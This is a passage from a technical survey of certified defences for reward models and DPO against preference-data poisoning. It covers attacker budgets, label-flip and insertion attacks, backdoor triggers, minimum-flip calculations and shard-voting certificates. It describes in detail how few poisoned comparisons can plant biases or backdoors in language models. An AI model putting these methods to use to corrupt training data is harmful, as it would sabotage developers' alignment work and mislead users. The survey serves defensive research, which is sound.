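# Certified robustness of preference and reward models against data poisoning

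## What is learned from preference data, and what does it mean to certify it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses, so that the preferred ones score higher, and then train the language model to write high-scoring responses. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way of making language models more helpful and less harmful. The comparisons come from paid workers, ordinary users and public datasets, and some may come from a person who wants the resulting model to misbehave. Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training data to alter the trained model.

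Developers usually test a defence against poisoning with known attacks, which leaves open whether a better attack would succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, known or unknown, can change a stated quantity by more than a stated amount. Researchers have developed such proofs mostly for classifiers and have computed few on preference data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) knew of only limited earlier work directly on certified defences for generated text.

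### How comparisons become rewards

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, where y⁺ is marked as preferred. The dataset contains N pairs.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical way of collecting such pairs. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model built by Anthropic. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two possible replies and picked one. In one version of the task, workers were asked to pick the more helpful and honest reply. In a "red-teaming" version, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and were asked to pick the more harmful reply. The base dataset holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped comparisons at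 the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

To turn pairs into scores, both groups relied on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference of the two rewards:

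P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. If the pairs are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over its N pairs, and maximising it amounts to minimising the loss

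L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A preference pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the model already scores the preferred response far above the other, but a great deal when the model has the order wrong. Fitting a reward model is therefore a form of classification, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes the model as a classifier between preferred and rejected responses. A label flip swaps the preferred and rejected labels without changing the text of the responses, so it changes only the sign of the score difference inside σ.

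The formula depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data do not determine that constant, and a statement such as "the reward of this response moved by 0.3" is meaningless until the constant is fixed. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations written by their contractors averaged zero. A bound on how far poisoning can move rewards must therefore apply to differences, or to rewards after some such normalisation.

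The likelihood also has no maximum at finite rewards when one response wins every comparison it enters, because a larger difference always fits slightly better. A penalty on large parameters removes the problem. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) uses linear rewards r(x, y) = ω·φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt and response into a fixed list of numbers and ω holds the weights to fit. It adds the penalty (λ/2)‖ω‖² to the loss. Without the penalty, some of the quantities that a certificate is supposed to bound would be infinite.

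### From rewards to a policy, with or without a reward model

The language model in training is the policy, written π. Training begins from a reference model π₀, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model had training data and is reasonably accurate. In practice, developers approach the maximum with reinforcement learning, in which they sample responses, score them and adjust the policy.

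Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves out both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

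r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels as soon as one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

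The policy now also serves as a reward model, with β log(π/π₀) as its implicit reward. During training, each pair's gradient gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the more confidently the policy currently misorders the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the weighting also gives close to full weight to a poisoned pair whose flipped label contradicts the rest of the data, because the loss treats it the same as a pair the policy has not yet learned.

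### A worked example: 60 to 40

Suppose that a dataset holds 100 comparisons of the same two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and that A wins 60 of them. Let d be the reward difference r(A) − r(B). The log-likelihood is 60 log σ(d) + 40 log σ(−d), which peaks where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = ln(60/40) = 0.41. If an attacker flips k of the wins for A into wins for B, the fitted difference becomes

d(k) = ln[(60 − k)/(40 + k)].

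Five flips roughly halve the difference, to 0.20, and ten bring it to zero. The eleventh makes the count 49 to 51 and the difference −0.04, so B now ranks above A.

Only the count enters the likelihood, so no other choice of ten labels can do more damage. The prediction "A is not ranked below B" holds under every attack with ten flips but fails under some attack with eleven. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget k for which someone has proved that the prediction does not change, and here it is exactly 10. The stricter prediction "A is ranked above B" fails at a tie, so its radius is 9. If A has a wins and B has b, the radius of "not below" is (a − b)/2, rounded down.

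The flips' effect on the policy also depends on β. By the exact solution above, training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(d/β), which equals (60/40)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A single flip lowers it to about 38, although the ranking of A and B is still far from reversing.

The example is easy for two reasons. First, its threshold is known exactly, because the proof covers ten flips and the attack succeeds with eleven. For a real reward model, a proof gives a number of poisoned pairs that is certainly harmless, a successful attack gives a number that is certainly harmful, and the true threshold lies somewhere between them, often far from both. Second, all 100 pairs are alike. In the data of Bai and colleagues, the pairs come from free conversation, and the reward model has to apply what it learns from one pair to others through shared parameters.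 A flipped label therefore also changes the scores of responses that the attacker never touched, and the effect depends on which labels the attacker chooses. There are about 6 × 10⁴² ways to choose ten pairs out of 86,000. Nobody can retrain the model on each of them, so a certificate needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

### Who could poison the data

Paid annotators have the most direct access. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. If they had contributed equally, each would have supplied 4%, or about 3,400 pairs in a dataset the size of the base set. The researchers did not screen workers for agreement with anyone else's labels, and when they checked afterwards, workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues selected their contractors with a screening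 test, and those contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A malicious label does not stand out among this much honest disagreement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening cannot reliably find one, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against.

Wu and colleagues also list ways to poison preference data. An attacker can sign up on a crowdsourcing platform, bribe people who already work there, open fake accounts, or install malware that submits comparisons in a user's name. All of these take money or effort, so Wu and colleagues assume a cap on the number of labels the attacker can flip. Human rating is still in use. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, relaying an investigation by 404 Media in September 2026, describes hundreds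 of contractors who judge the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

Users are a second source of labels and are harder to vet. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the April 2025 update of ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on this kind of system by someone with an ordinary account, who chooses the prompt and the vote while the model writes the response. But an attacker who wants a particular text in the training data can ask the model to produce it.

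Suppliers of public datasets can also alter anything before a developer downloads it. Some public labels are inferred from data that people produced for other purposes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset as a collection of online comments in which one comment is treated as preferred to another if it received more votes without having been visible for longer. Anyone who could vote on those comments could in principle have influenced the labels without having access to the dataset or knowing it would exist.

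### What the attacker can do

These routes give attackers different powers, and a certificate holds only against the powers assumed in its proof. The most limited attacker can only flip labels. Wu and colleagues adopt this model, arguing that the items to compare are usually fixed before anyone sees them. The model fits Ouyang and colleagues' contractors fairly well, since most of their ranking work was on model-written responses to prompts they were given. It fits Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers less well, because those workers also wrote the prompts. A proof that covers only label flips would not cover an attack made through those prompts.

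A stronger attacker can insert pairs, delete them or edit their text. In the 60–40 example, inserting twenty wins for B produces a tie, and a twenty-first reverses the order. Deleting wins for A has the same effect at the same numbers, and each flip is equivalent to one deletion plus one insertion. An attacker who can edit text can do all of this and can also plant text that no honest pair contains, such as a trigger phrase that later sets off the unwanted behaviour. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds invented pairs to an existing dataset and tries to push the learner to a chosen policy with as few additions as possible. They assume this attacker knows the whole learning problem and can find, for any direction in the feature space, two responses that differ in that direction. Hardly any real attacker could do so exactly, but a limit that holds against this attacker also holds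 against weaker ones.

What the attacker knows matters much more for attacks than for certificates. Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's architecture and the full dataset from attackers who lack one or both. Ghitu and Wicker assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the data, the order of training and all the settings. For a single training run on a finished dataset, this assumption doesn't make a certificate harder to prove, since a proof about every dataset within the budget already includes whichever one a fully informed attacker would pick.

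A certificate for a fixed dataset does not cover poisoning when collection and training alternate. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and put the new versions in front of the same pool of workers. An adaptive attacker, unlike one who fixes all the poison in advance, can watch each new model and choose the next labels accordingly. Even if the attacker does not adapt, a poisoned pair in the first week alters the model whose replies workers compare in the second, so honest workers produce different pairs than they otherwise would have. After a few rounds, the dataset may differ from its unpoisoned counterpart in far more places than the attacker touched.

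### Counting the budget

The budget k is the largest number of preference pairs the attacker may poison, and the poisoned fraction is ε = k/N. Ten flips are 10% of the data in the worked example and about 0.01% of the 86,000 base comparisons of Bai and colleagues. Both k and ε are useful, because a certificate for ten pairs may be impressive in a small dataset and negligible in a large one, and an attacker with a fixed number of accounts controls a smaller fraction of the data as the dataset grows.

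Papers differ in how they count changes to a dataset. Ghitu and Wicker measure the budget by the symmetric difference of two datasets, which is the number of items that appear in one but not the other. A flipped pair counts twice because the original is removed and the flipped version is added, so ten flips use a budget of 20. They also define the radius as the smallest budget at which the output can change. For the same prediction and the same way of counting, their radius is therefore one more than the largest safe budget.

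The number of flipped pairs does not directly indicate how many people flipped them. A contractor who reverses a single ranking of nine responses flips 36 pairs, more than three times as many as a certificate for ten pairs would cover. One prolific crowdworker could account for thousands. Whether a given k is realistic therefore depends partly on how much each person is allowed to contribute. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, although that rule did not limit labels.

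The defender never sees the clean data but can still compute the certificate from the received data, poisoned or not. If the attacker flipped at most ten labels, flipping those labels back recovers the clean data, so the clean data is within ten flips of what the defender received. If the received count is 60 to 40 in favor of A over B, the honest count was between 50–50 and 70–30, and A was never below B in that range. If the attacker can only insert pairs, recovering the clean data means deleting pairs, so the proof has to cover deletions instead.

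### Three kinds of guarantee

Proofs about poisoned data bound different quantities, and the differences are easy to lose when all of them go by the name of robustness.

A prediction certificate guarantees that a particular output does not change. The output may be the order in which a reward model ranks two responses, or the next word fragment (token) that a policy produces. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, calls such defences pointwise-certified because each proof applies to a single input. He demonstrated them on image classifiers, not preference data. For generated text, Ghitu and Wicker define two properties. A response is *stable* if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens, and *valid* if no such attack can make the model produce something from a list of harmful outputs. The distinction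 is useful because a changed token is often harmless, as when an answer opens with "To" instead of "You". Validity also differs somewhat from other prediction certificates because it rules out named outputs regardless of what the unpoisoned model would have written.

A shift bound limits how far parameters, rewards or probabilities can move. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) takes this view of DPO and measures how far flipped labels move the result from what DPO would have learned on clean data. In the 60–40 example, ten flips can move the reward difference by at most 0.44, which happens when they change the count to 70–30. Ten flips in the other direction produce a tie and move it by 0.41. Forty flips in A's favour would change the count to 100–0, and without a penalty on large parameters there would be no finite bound.

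A shift bound yields a prediction certificate whenever the bound is smaller than the margin, but the certificate may understate how many flips the prediction can withstand. In the example, the largest move with nine flips is 0.39, less than the margin of 0.41, so the order is safe. With ten flips it is 0.44, more than the margin, so the bound no longer certifies the order, even though ten flips cannot put A below B. This happens because the bound covers movement in both directions, while only one threatens the ranking. Here the certificate falls short by one flip out of ten, but the gap can be far larger when the model has millions of parameters and the bound covers movement in every direction.

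Prediction certificates and shift bounds normally compare the trained model with the clean model, which the same training procedure would have produced from unpoisoned data. Because two training runs on identical data can produce different models, the comparison must use the same random choices for both models, or the proof must average over those choices. The clean model is only a reference point, since it reflects the honest annotators' mistakes and the training method's defects.

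Under a recovery guarantee, the learner ends within a stated distance of the true reward, or of the best policy under it. This is more ambitious than the other two kinds of guarantee and requires assumptions that they don't. There has to be a true reward, honest labels have to follow it (usually through the Bradley-Terry model), and the data need coverage, meaning that the comparisons must tell the learner enough about the responses that good policies would give. A recovery guarantee must also account for ordinary sampling error. Suppose again that the received count is 60 to 40 for A, with at most ten flips. A's honest share of wins was then between 50% and 70%. A sample of 100 adds an uncertainty of about ten percentage points on either side, so the true probability that people prefer A could be from roughly 40% to 80%. B may therefore be the better response even though the prediction certificate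 of radius 10 is sound. Collecting more data would shrink the sampling error, but the ten points of uncertainty from poisoning would remain as long as the attacker controlled the same fraction of the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* treats labels that are wrong at random, which are easier to correct for because their errors follow a pattern that the learner can model.

Rosenfeld acknowledges that his type of certificate does not show that a prediction is correct: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." Bai and colleagues describe what such an error might look like in a reward model. They had their models compare two answers to a question about American presidential elections, one that admitted ignorance and one that was long, fluent and wrong about the number of electors. The models strongly preferred the wrong answer, possibly because researchers had written it and nothing like it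 occurred in the training data. Nobody has computed a certificate for that comparison, but large margins tend to go with large certified radii, so an error with a margin this large could well be among the predictions best protected against poisoning.

A certificate for one input does not protect another. If a second prompt in the same dataset has a count of 52 to 48, its radius is 2, so an attacker can reverse it with three flips, even though ten would not change the result for the first prompt. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is correct and provably unchanged at a given budget. For a reward model, "correct" can only mean agreement with human labels on held-out pairs, and those labels need to be free of poison too.

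## How few poisoned comparisons does an attack need?

If an attack succeeds with k poisoned pairs, no valid certificate for the same model and goal can cover k. In the example of 60 wins to 40, eleven flips put B above A, so any proof of robustness to eleven flips must contain an error. An attack disproves a certificate only if the clean model would have behaved differently and the attacker used no powers that the certificate excludes.

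### Experiments on trained models

Wu and colleagues, whose attacker can only flip labels, tried to make reward models rank responses selected by the attacker above others. Flipping 0.3% of the labels achieved this almost every time for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B and trained on safety comparisons. In a dataset of 86,000 pairs, that would be 258 flips. Several existing defences made almost no difference to this attack. They also attacked reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, where they often needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels. No attack method was best everywhere, and simple heuristics sometimes beat an elaborate optimisation, so the smallest budget found so far for a given model may be well above the smallest that would work.

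An attacker who can insert pairs also chooses their text. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's dataset (Bai and colleagues), and 3,500 pairs (1%) to the 349,000 training pairs of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They trained a reward model on each, starting from Google's FLAN-T5 XL, and measured how often it ranked a response with the wanted kind of mention above the response that people had preferred. On the Anthropic data, the rate rose from 22% to 88% on average. The poison therefore reversed at least 65% of these test comparisons, and none of those can have a certified radius of 2,000 or more against insertions. On the Stanford data, the rate rose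 from 65% to 90%, which is weaker evidence because the clean model already ranked most of the wanted responses first.

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs stayed at 72–73% in both cases, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a language model by sampling 32 responses to each prompt, keeping the one that the reward model scored highest and fine-tuning on the results. One round of this training doubled the frequency of the responses the attacker wanted in most of their experiments. The language model's initial fine-tuning data had also included poisoned responses, and the attack weakened when the researchers used separate data for the two stages.

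Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough to make a DPO-trained model produce harmful responses. They tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. They also report that under PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, an attacker must poison at least 4% of the data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. That 4% reflects the attacks known at the time, and a better attack could lower it. Hillel and colleagues point out that *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, and *Best-of-Venom* both assume the attacker controls the prompt and the response.

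Hillel and colleagues drop that assumption, since their attacker has only an ordinary user's account. In one test, they mixed 200 poisoned items into a dataset of 2,000 to try to make Zephyr-7B treat a fictional animal as real. The share of multiple-choice answers that did so rose from 5% to 65%. This test used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad rather than on preference pairs. With DPO on pairs made from the same data, Hillel and colleagues report 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions. They call the two effects comparable, but the figures suggest that the attack is much weaker under DPO.

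The most recent of these experiments leaves every label correct. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacks DPO training of models that answer questions about images. The attacker adds preference pairs in which the preferred answer is the better one, but alters each pixel of the image by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for most people to notice. Jian and Yang started from 12,283 clean pairs and added 2%, about 246. After training, Qwen3-VL-2B described red traffic lights as green on 98% of held-out photographs, compared with 1% after clean training. Replacing the computed alterations with random noise left the rate at 1%. Making the same model call red cars blue was harder, and worked on only 66.5% of photographs even with 5% poison. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B was more vulnerable to this second attack, giving the wrong colour 86% of the time with the same share of poison.

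Jian and Yang also ran a cruder attack that left the images unchanged and added pairs with swapped labels. It did about as well, with 98.5% on traffic lights and 64% on cars. Altering the images therefore helped the attacker avoid detection more than it strengthened the attack. An inspector who checked every label in the altered-image attack would find nothing wrong, and a certificate that covers only label flips would not apply to it.

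### What a target costs in theory

The attacks in these experiments succeeded, but smaller budgets might also have worked. To find the smallest sufficient budget, theorists fix a target reward or policy and calculate how much poisoned data the attacker needs to reach it.

Nika and colleagues do this for inserted pairs. The simplest case has a linear reward ω·φ, the penalty (λ/2)‖ω‖² on large weights and no honest data at all. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the weights ω†, and inserts n identical pairs. Let z be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let a = ω†·z be the margin by which the target reward favours the preferred response. Training ends where the pull of the pairs balances the pull of the penalty:

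n z/(1 + e^a) = λω†.

Taking the inner product of both sides with ω† gives

n · a/(1 + e^a) = λ‖ω†‖².

The factor a/(1 + e^a) peaks at 0.278, near a = 1.28. A pair with a smaller margin has little effect on the weights, and a pair with a larger margin stops affecting them once the model has learned it. The attacker therefore needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 pairs, and Nika and colleagues show that this number, rounded up, is enough. With λ = 1 and weights of length 10, it comes to 360 pairs. Mixing different pairs would not lower the number, because the same limit applies to each pair.

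The calculation for DPO is similar, but the distance between the target policy's parameters, θ†, and the reference policy's, θ₀, replaces the length of ω†. Apart from rounding and a tolerance for near misses, the attacker needs λ‖θ† − θ₀‖²/0.278 pairs. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less exposed than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy.

The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty. Their version of DPO adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the original loss of Rafailov and colleagues, and their lower bound disappears without it. The size of the advantage also depends on what the penalty acts on. If both methods use the same features, the reward that produces the target policy has weights ω† = β(θ† − θ₀). For the same λ, attacking RLHF then takes only β² times as many poisoned pairs as attacking DPO, or a hundredth as many when β = 0.1, because the penalty restrains rewards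 much less than policy parameters.

The theory also assumes an unrealistically capable attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments instead suggest that DPO is more vulnerable, but they concern backdoors in neural networks, so they do not contradict the theory.

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates the fewest flips that produce a given linear reward. When the features are fixed, the labels affect the fitted reward only through a sum of feature differences, a vector with one entry per feature. If the dataset has more pairs than features, many sets of flips produce the same sum and therefore the same reward, so the attacker can pick the smallest set.

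In the 60–40 example, an attacker might flip twenty of A's wins and nine of B's, which gives 49 to 51 at a cost of 29 flips. Eleven flips of A's wins give the same result. Kusaka and colleagues' lower bound finds this number without a search. Write the planned changes as a list δ with an entry of −1, 0 or +1 for each pair, and let Pδ be the part of the list that affects the fitted reward. Any attack that produces the same reward then needs at least

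‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖∞

flips, where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and the denominator is the largest entry in absolute value. In the example, P spreads the net change of eleven evenly over 100 pairs, with 0.11 on each. The bound is 1.21/0.11 = 11, which is exact. On synthetic data with many features, the lower bound and a practical estimate of the cost differed by a factor of three to four.

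Kusaka and colleagues also used their method to reduce the number of flipped labels in an existing attack, which flips 5% of the labels to make a language model more long-winded. On a 160,800-pair version of Anthropic's preference data, they cut the number of flips by 20–30%, from 8,040 to between about 5,600 and 6,400 depending on the model. The reduction was 8–13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was none on a dataset with fewer pairs than the models had features. They trained all the models' weights with DPO, so the theory for fixed features no longer applied exactly. On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. For example, it made the responses of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack.

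Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study the same kind of attacker against DPO. They consider log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Flipping pair i then changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector vᵢ, whatever the current weights. Training ends where the gradient is zero. To make it end at a target θ†, the flips have to cancel the gradient g that the clean data produce there:

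sum of vᵢ over the flipped pairs = −g.

The attacker must now sum to −g using as few vectors as possible from a fixed collection, each at most once. This is a sparse approximation problem. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and for some targets no set of flips works. The sum need not be exact, however. If it differs from −g by ε, the trained weights differ from the target by at most ε/m, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

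This formulation also shows when an attack is impossible. Let B be the length of the longest vᵢ, and let μ, called the coherence, be the largest cosine between any two of the vectors, ignoring sign. Yang and colleagues prove that no K flips can bring the error down to ε if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

Suppose g is ten times as long as B and the match has to be exact. The attacker needs at least ten flips if they all push in the same direction (μ = 1), and at least 100 if they push at right angles to one another (μ = 0). In this setting, varied data are harder to poison than repetitive data. Yang and colleagues call such conditions robustness certificates, but each one rules out only a single target policy. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave usually has many acceptable targets, and a certificate for the model's behaviour has to exclude them all.

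Low coherence raises the number of flips needed, but it also makes the right flips easier to find. Yang and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose vector best matches what remains of the target. If some set of K flips cancels g exactly and all the vectors have equal length, the method is guaranteed to find that set when μ < 1/(2K − 1). For ten flips, the guarantee requires μ to be below 1/19. In a synthetic test with μ = 0.197, the guarantee covered only up to three flips, but the method still found most of the right ones well beyond that number. A slower method, based on lattice reduction, looks for the smallest possible set. Its underlying objective is guaranteed to pick out a smallest set only if every smaller set leaves a large enough error, and checking this in advance would require searching through those smaller sets.

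On the Stanford data, Yang and colleagues planted a known solution of seven flips among 50 pairs and another of ten flips among 401. Both methods recovered the seven flips exactly, and retraining on the altered data produced a policy close to the target. Because the researchers chose targets they knew were reachable, these tests measure how well an attacker can find a small set of flips, not how many flips it would take to make a full-size language model harmful.

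### Does the number grow with the dataset?

When one response beats another in 60 of 100 comparisons, an attacker must flip 11 of them to reverse the majority. With 600 wins to 400, the attacker needs 101 flips, which is still about a tenth of the data. But if nobody has compared two other responses, and the model learns a separate score for each response, a single inserted pair decides their order, however many other pairs the dataset contains.

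The balance of pulls that gave 360 pairs covers both situations. When honest data are present, an attacker who wants the reward weights ω† has to insert at least

[λ‖ω†‖² − Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(aᵢ))]/0.278

pairs, where aᵢ is the margin by which the target reward favours the honest choice in pair i. An honest pair on which the target reward is neutral has aᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the cost. A pair that the target reward would reverse by a margin of 1 adds about 2.6 poisoned pairs, and one that agrees with the target makes the attack cheaper. The number of poisoned pairs therefore grows with the dataset only as far as additional honest pairs contradict what the attacker wants.

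Nika and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their upper bounds grow in proportion to the dataset because they cover the case in which every honest pair opposes the target. Their lower bound for DPO is the number of poisoned pairs required without honest data, minus the size of the honest dataset, so it falls as the dataset grows. For a dataset of 86,000 pairs, it rules out no attack size unless λ‖θ† − θ₀‖² is more than about 24,000. Yang and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows linearly with the dataset, but the theorems do not prove this.

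Hillel and colleagues tried to make Zephyr-7B accept false financial news, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned items separately. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false headline on 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned items mattered much more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned items all push the model in one direction while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions, which corresponds to the case aᵢ = 0.

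This experiment used KTO rather than preference pairs, and its result does not extend to every kind of output. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, false claims about news or fictional animals appeared only when a very large share of the data was poisoned. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 items were poisoned, they appeared in 16% of the answers.

Hillel and colleagues cite similar evidence from Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). That study concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before anyone collects preferences, and it did not test preference data. Experiments on preference pairs do not settle whether the number stays near-constant there too. Baumgärtner and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned pairs on a small dataset and 3,500 on one eight times as large,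 but they did not measure the minimum needed for either. The reward models trained without poison also differed in how often they favoured the wanted responses.

The number of poisoned comparisons an attack needs limits what a certificate can guarantee. If 100 poisoned pairs were enough to achieve some goal at any dataset size, no certificate against that goal could tolerate poisoning of a fixed 1% of the data, because in a dataset of a million pairs it would have to withstand 10,000 poisoned ones.

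## How does voting among separately trained models give a guarantee?

The developer splits the data into disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and outputs whatever most of the models choose. A pair affects only the model trained on its own shard, so an attacker who changes a few pairs controls at most a few votes, whatever those pairs contain. Because this limit is known in advance, nobody has to retrain on every possible poisoned dataset. Levine and Feizi (2020) turned this idea into a certificate in *Deep Partition Aggregation* and tested it on image classifiers.

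### From a vote lead to a certified radius

Suppose the winning option leads the runner-up by g votes. Inserting or deleting one item changes one shard, and in the worst case that shard's model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes the lead is at least g − 2k, so the winner stays the same under any k insertions or deletions if g is at least 2k + 1. A lead of 2k is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner. With S shards, the certified radius is at most S/2.

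The proof assumes nothing about the type of model, the loss or the honest data, but each item's shard must depend on that item alone. Levine and Feizi assign shards with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each item into a number. If the developer instead assigned pairs in order of arrival, deleting the first pair would shift all the others and could change every shard. Each model must also be a fixed function of its shard, so Levine and Feizi sort the items before training and fix the random seed.

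No other information may pass from the full dataset to the individual models. Levine and Feizi found a small leak of this kind in a published training recipe, which normalised images with constants computed from the whole training set. In preference training, a leak could come from a starting model already fine-tuned on the poisoned data, or from a β tuned on all the pairs. Ghitu and Wicker, who applied voting to preference-trained language models, certify only against poisoning of the preference data and take the starting model as given.

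*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same proof covers backdoors, meaning inputs that contain a trigger, provided the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. However, the certificate has to come from the votes on the prompt with the trigger in it, because a large lead on the ordinary prompt does not protect the same prompt once someone adds the trigger.

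### A replaced pair can count twice

Replacing a pair is equivalent to deleting one pair and inserting another. If the hash sends the old and new versions to different shards, one replacement can affect two models. A lead of 2k + 1 votes survives k insertions or deletions, but surviving k replacements requires a lead of 4k + 1.

The developer can keep a label flip from affecting two shards by hashing the prompt and the two responses without regard to which response is marked as preferred. The flipped pair then stays in its original shard, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes is enough to guarantee the result against k flips. Levine and Feizi use this kind of label-blind assignment in a variant of their method for attackers who can only flip labels. It does not help against an attacker who edits the text, because the edited pair gets a new hash and can move to another shard.

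A developer could also put all of each annotator's comparisons in the same shard. The same proof would apply, but k would count corrupt annotators instead of corrupt pairs, so someone who reversed thousands of labels would still control only one vote. This would suit data like that of Bai and colleagues, where about 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the comparisons. An attacker with many accounts would still count once toward k for each account.

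### More shards, weaker models

Each model trains on only 1/S of the data, so adding shards raises the maximum radius but makes the individual models less accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 50 models classified 70% of test images correctly. Its median radius was nine, meaning that half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the median radius to five. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 45%, so fewer than half of the images could be both correct and certified. Models need far fewer examples to learn handwritten digits, and an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each was still 93% accurate, with a median radius of 509.

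When there are only two options, as when ranking two responses, and a share p of the S models votes for the winner, the lead is S(2p − 1) and the radius is roughly S(p − ½). For example, if 21 models split 15 to 6, the lead is nine and the radius is four. Doubling the number of shards increases the radius only if p − ½ shrinks by less than half. A large radius is harder to get with preference data, because honest annotators often disagree and p may not be far above ½ to begin with.

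Other methods may not be able to do much better against attackers who can insert arbitrary data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any learner. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the shard models use the most data-efficient learner for the task. That factor could be large in practice.

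### The run-off

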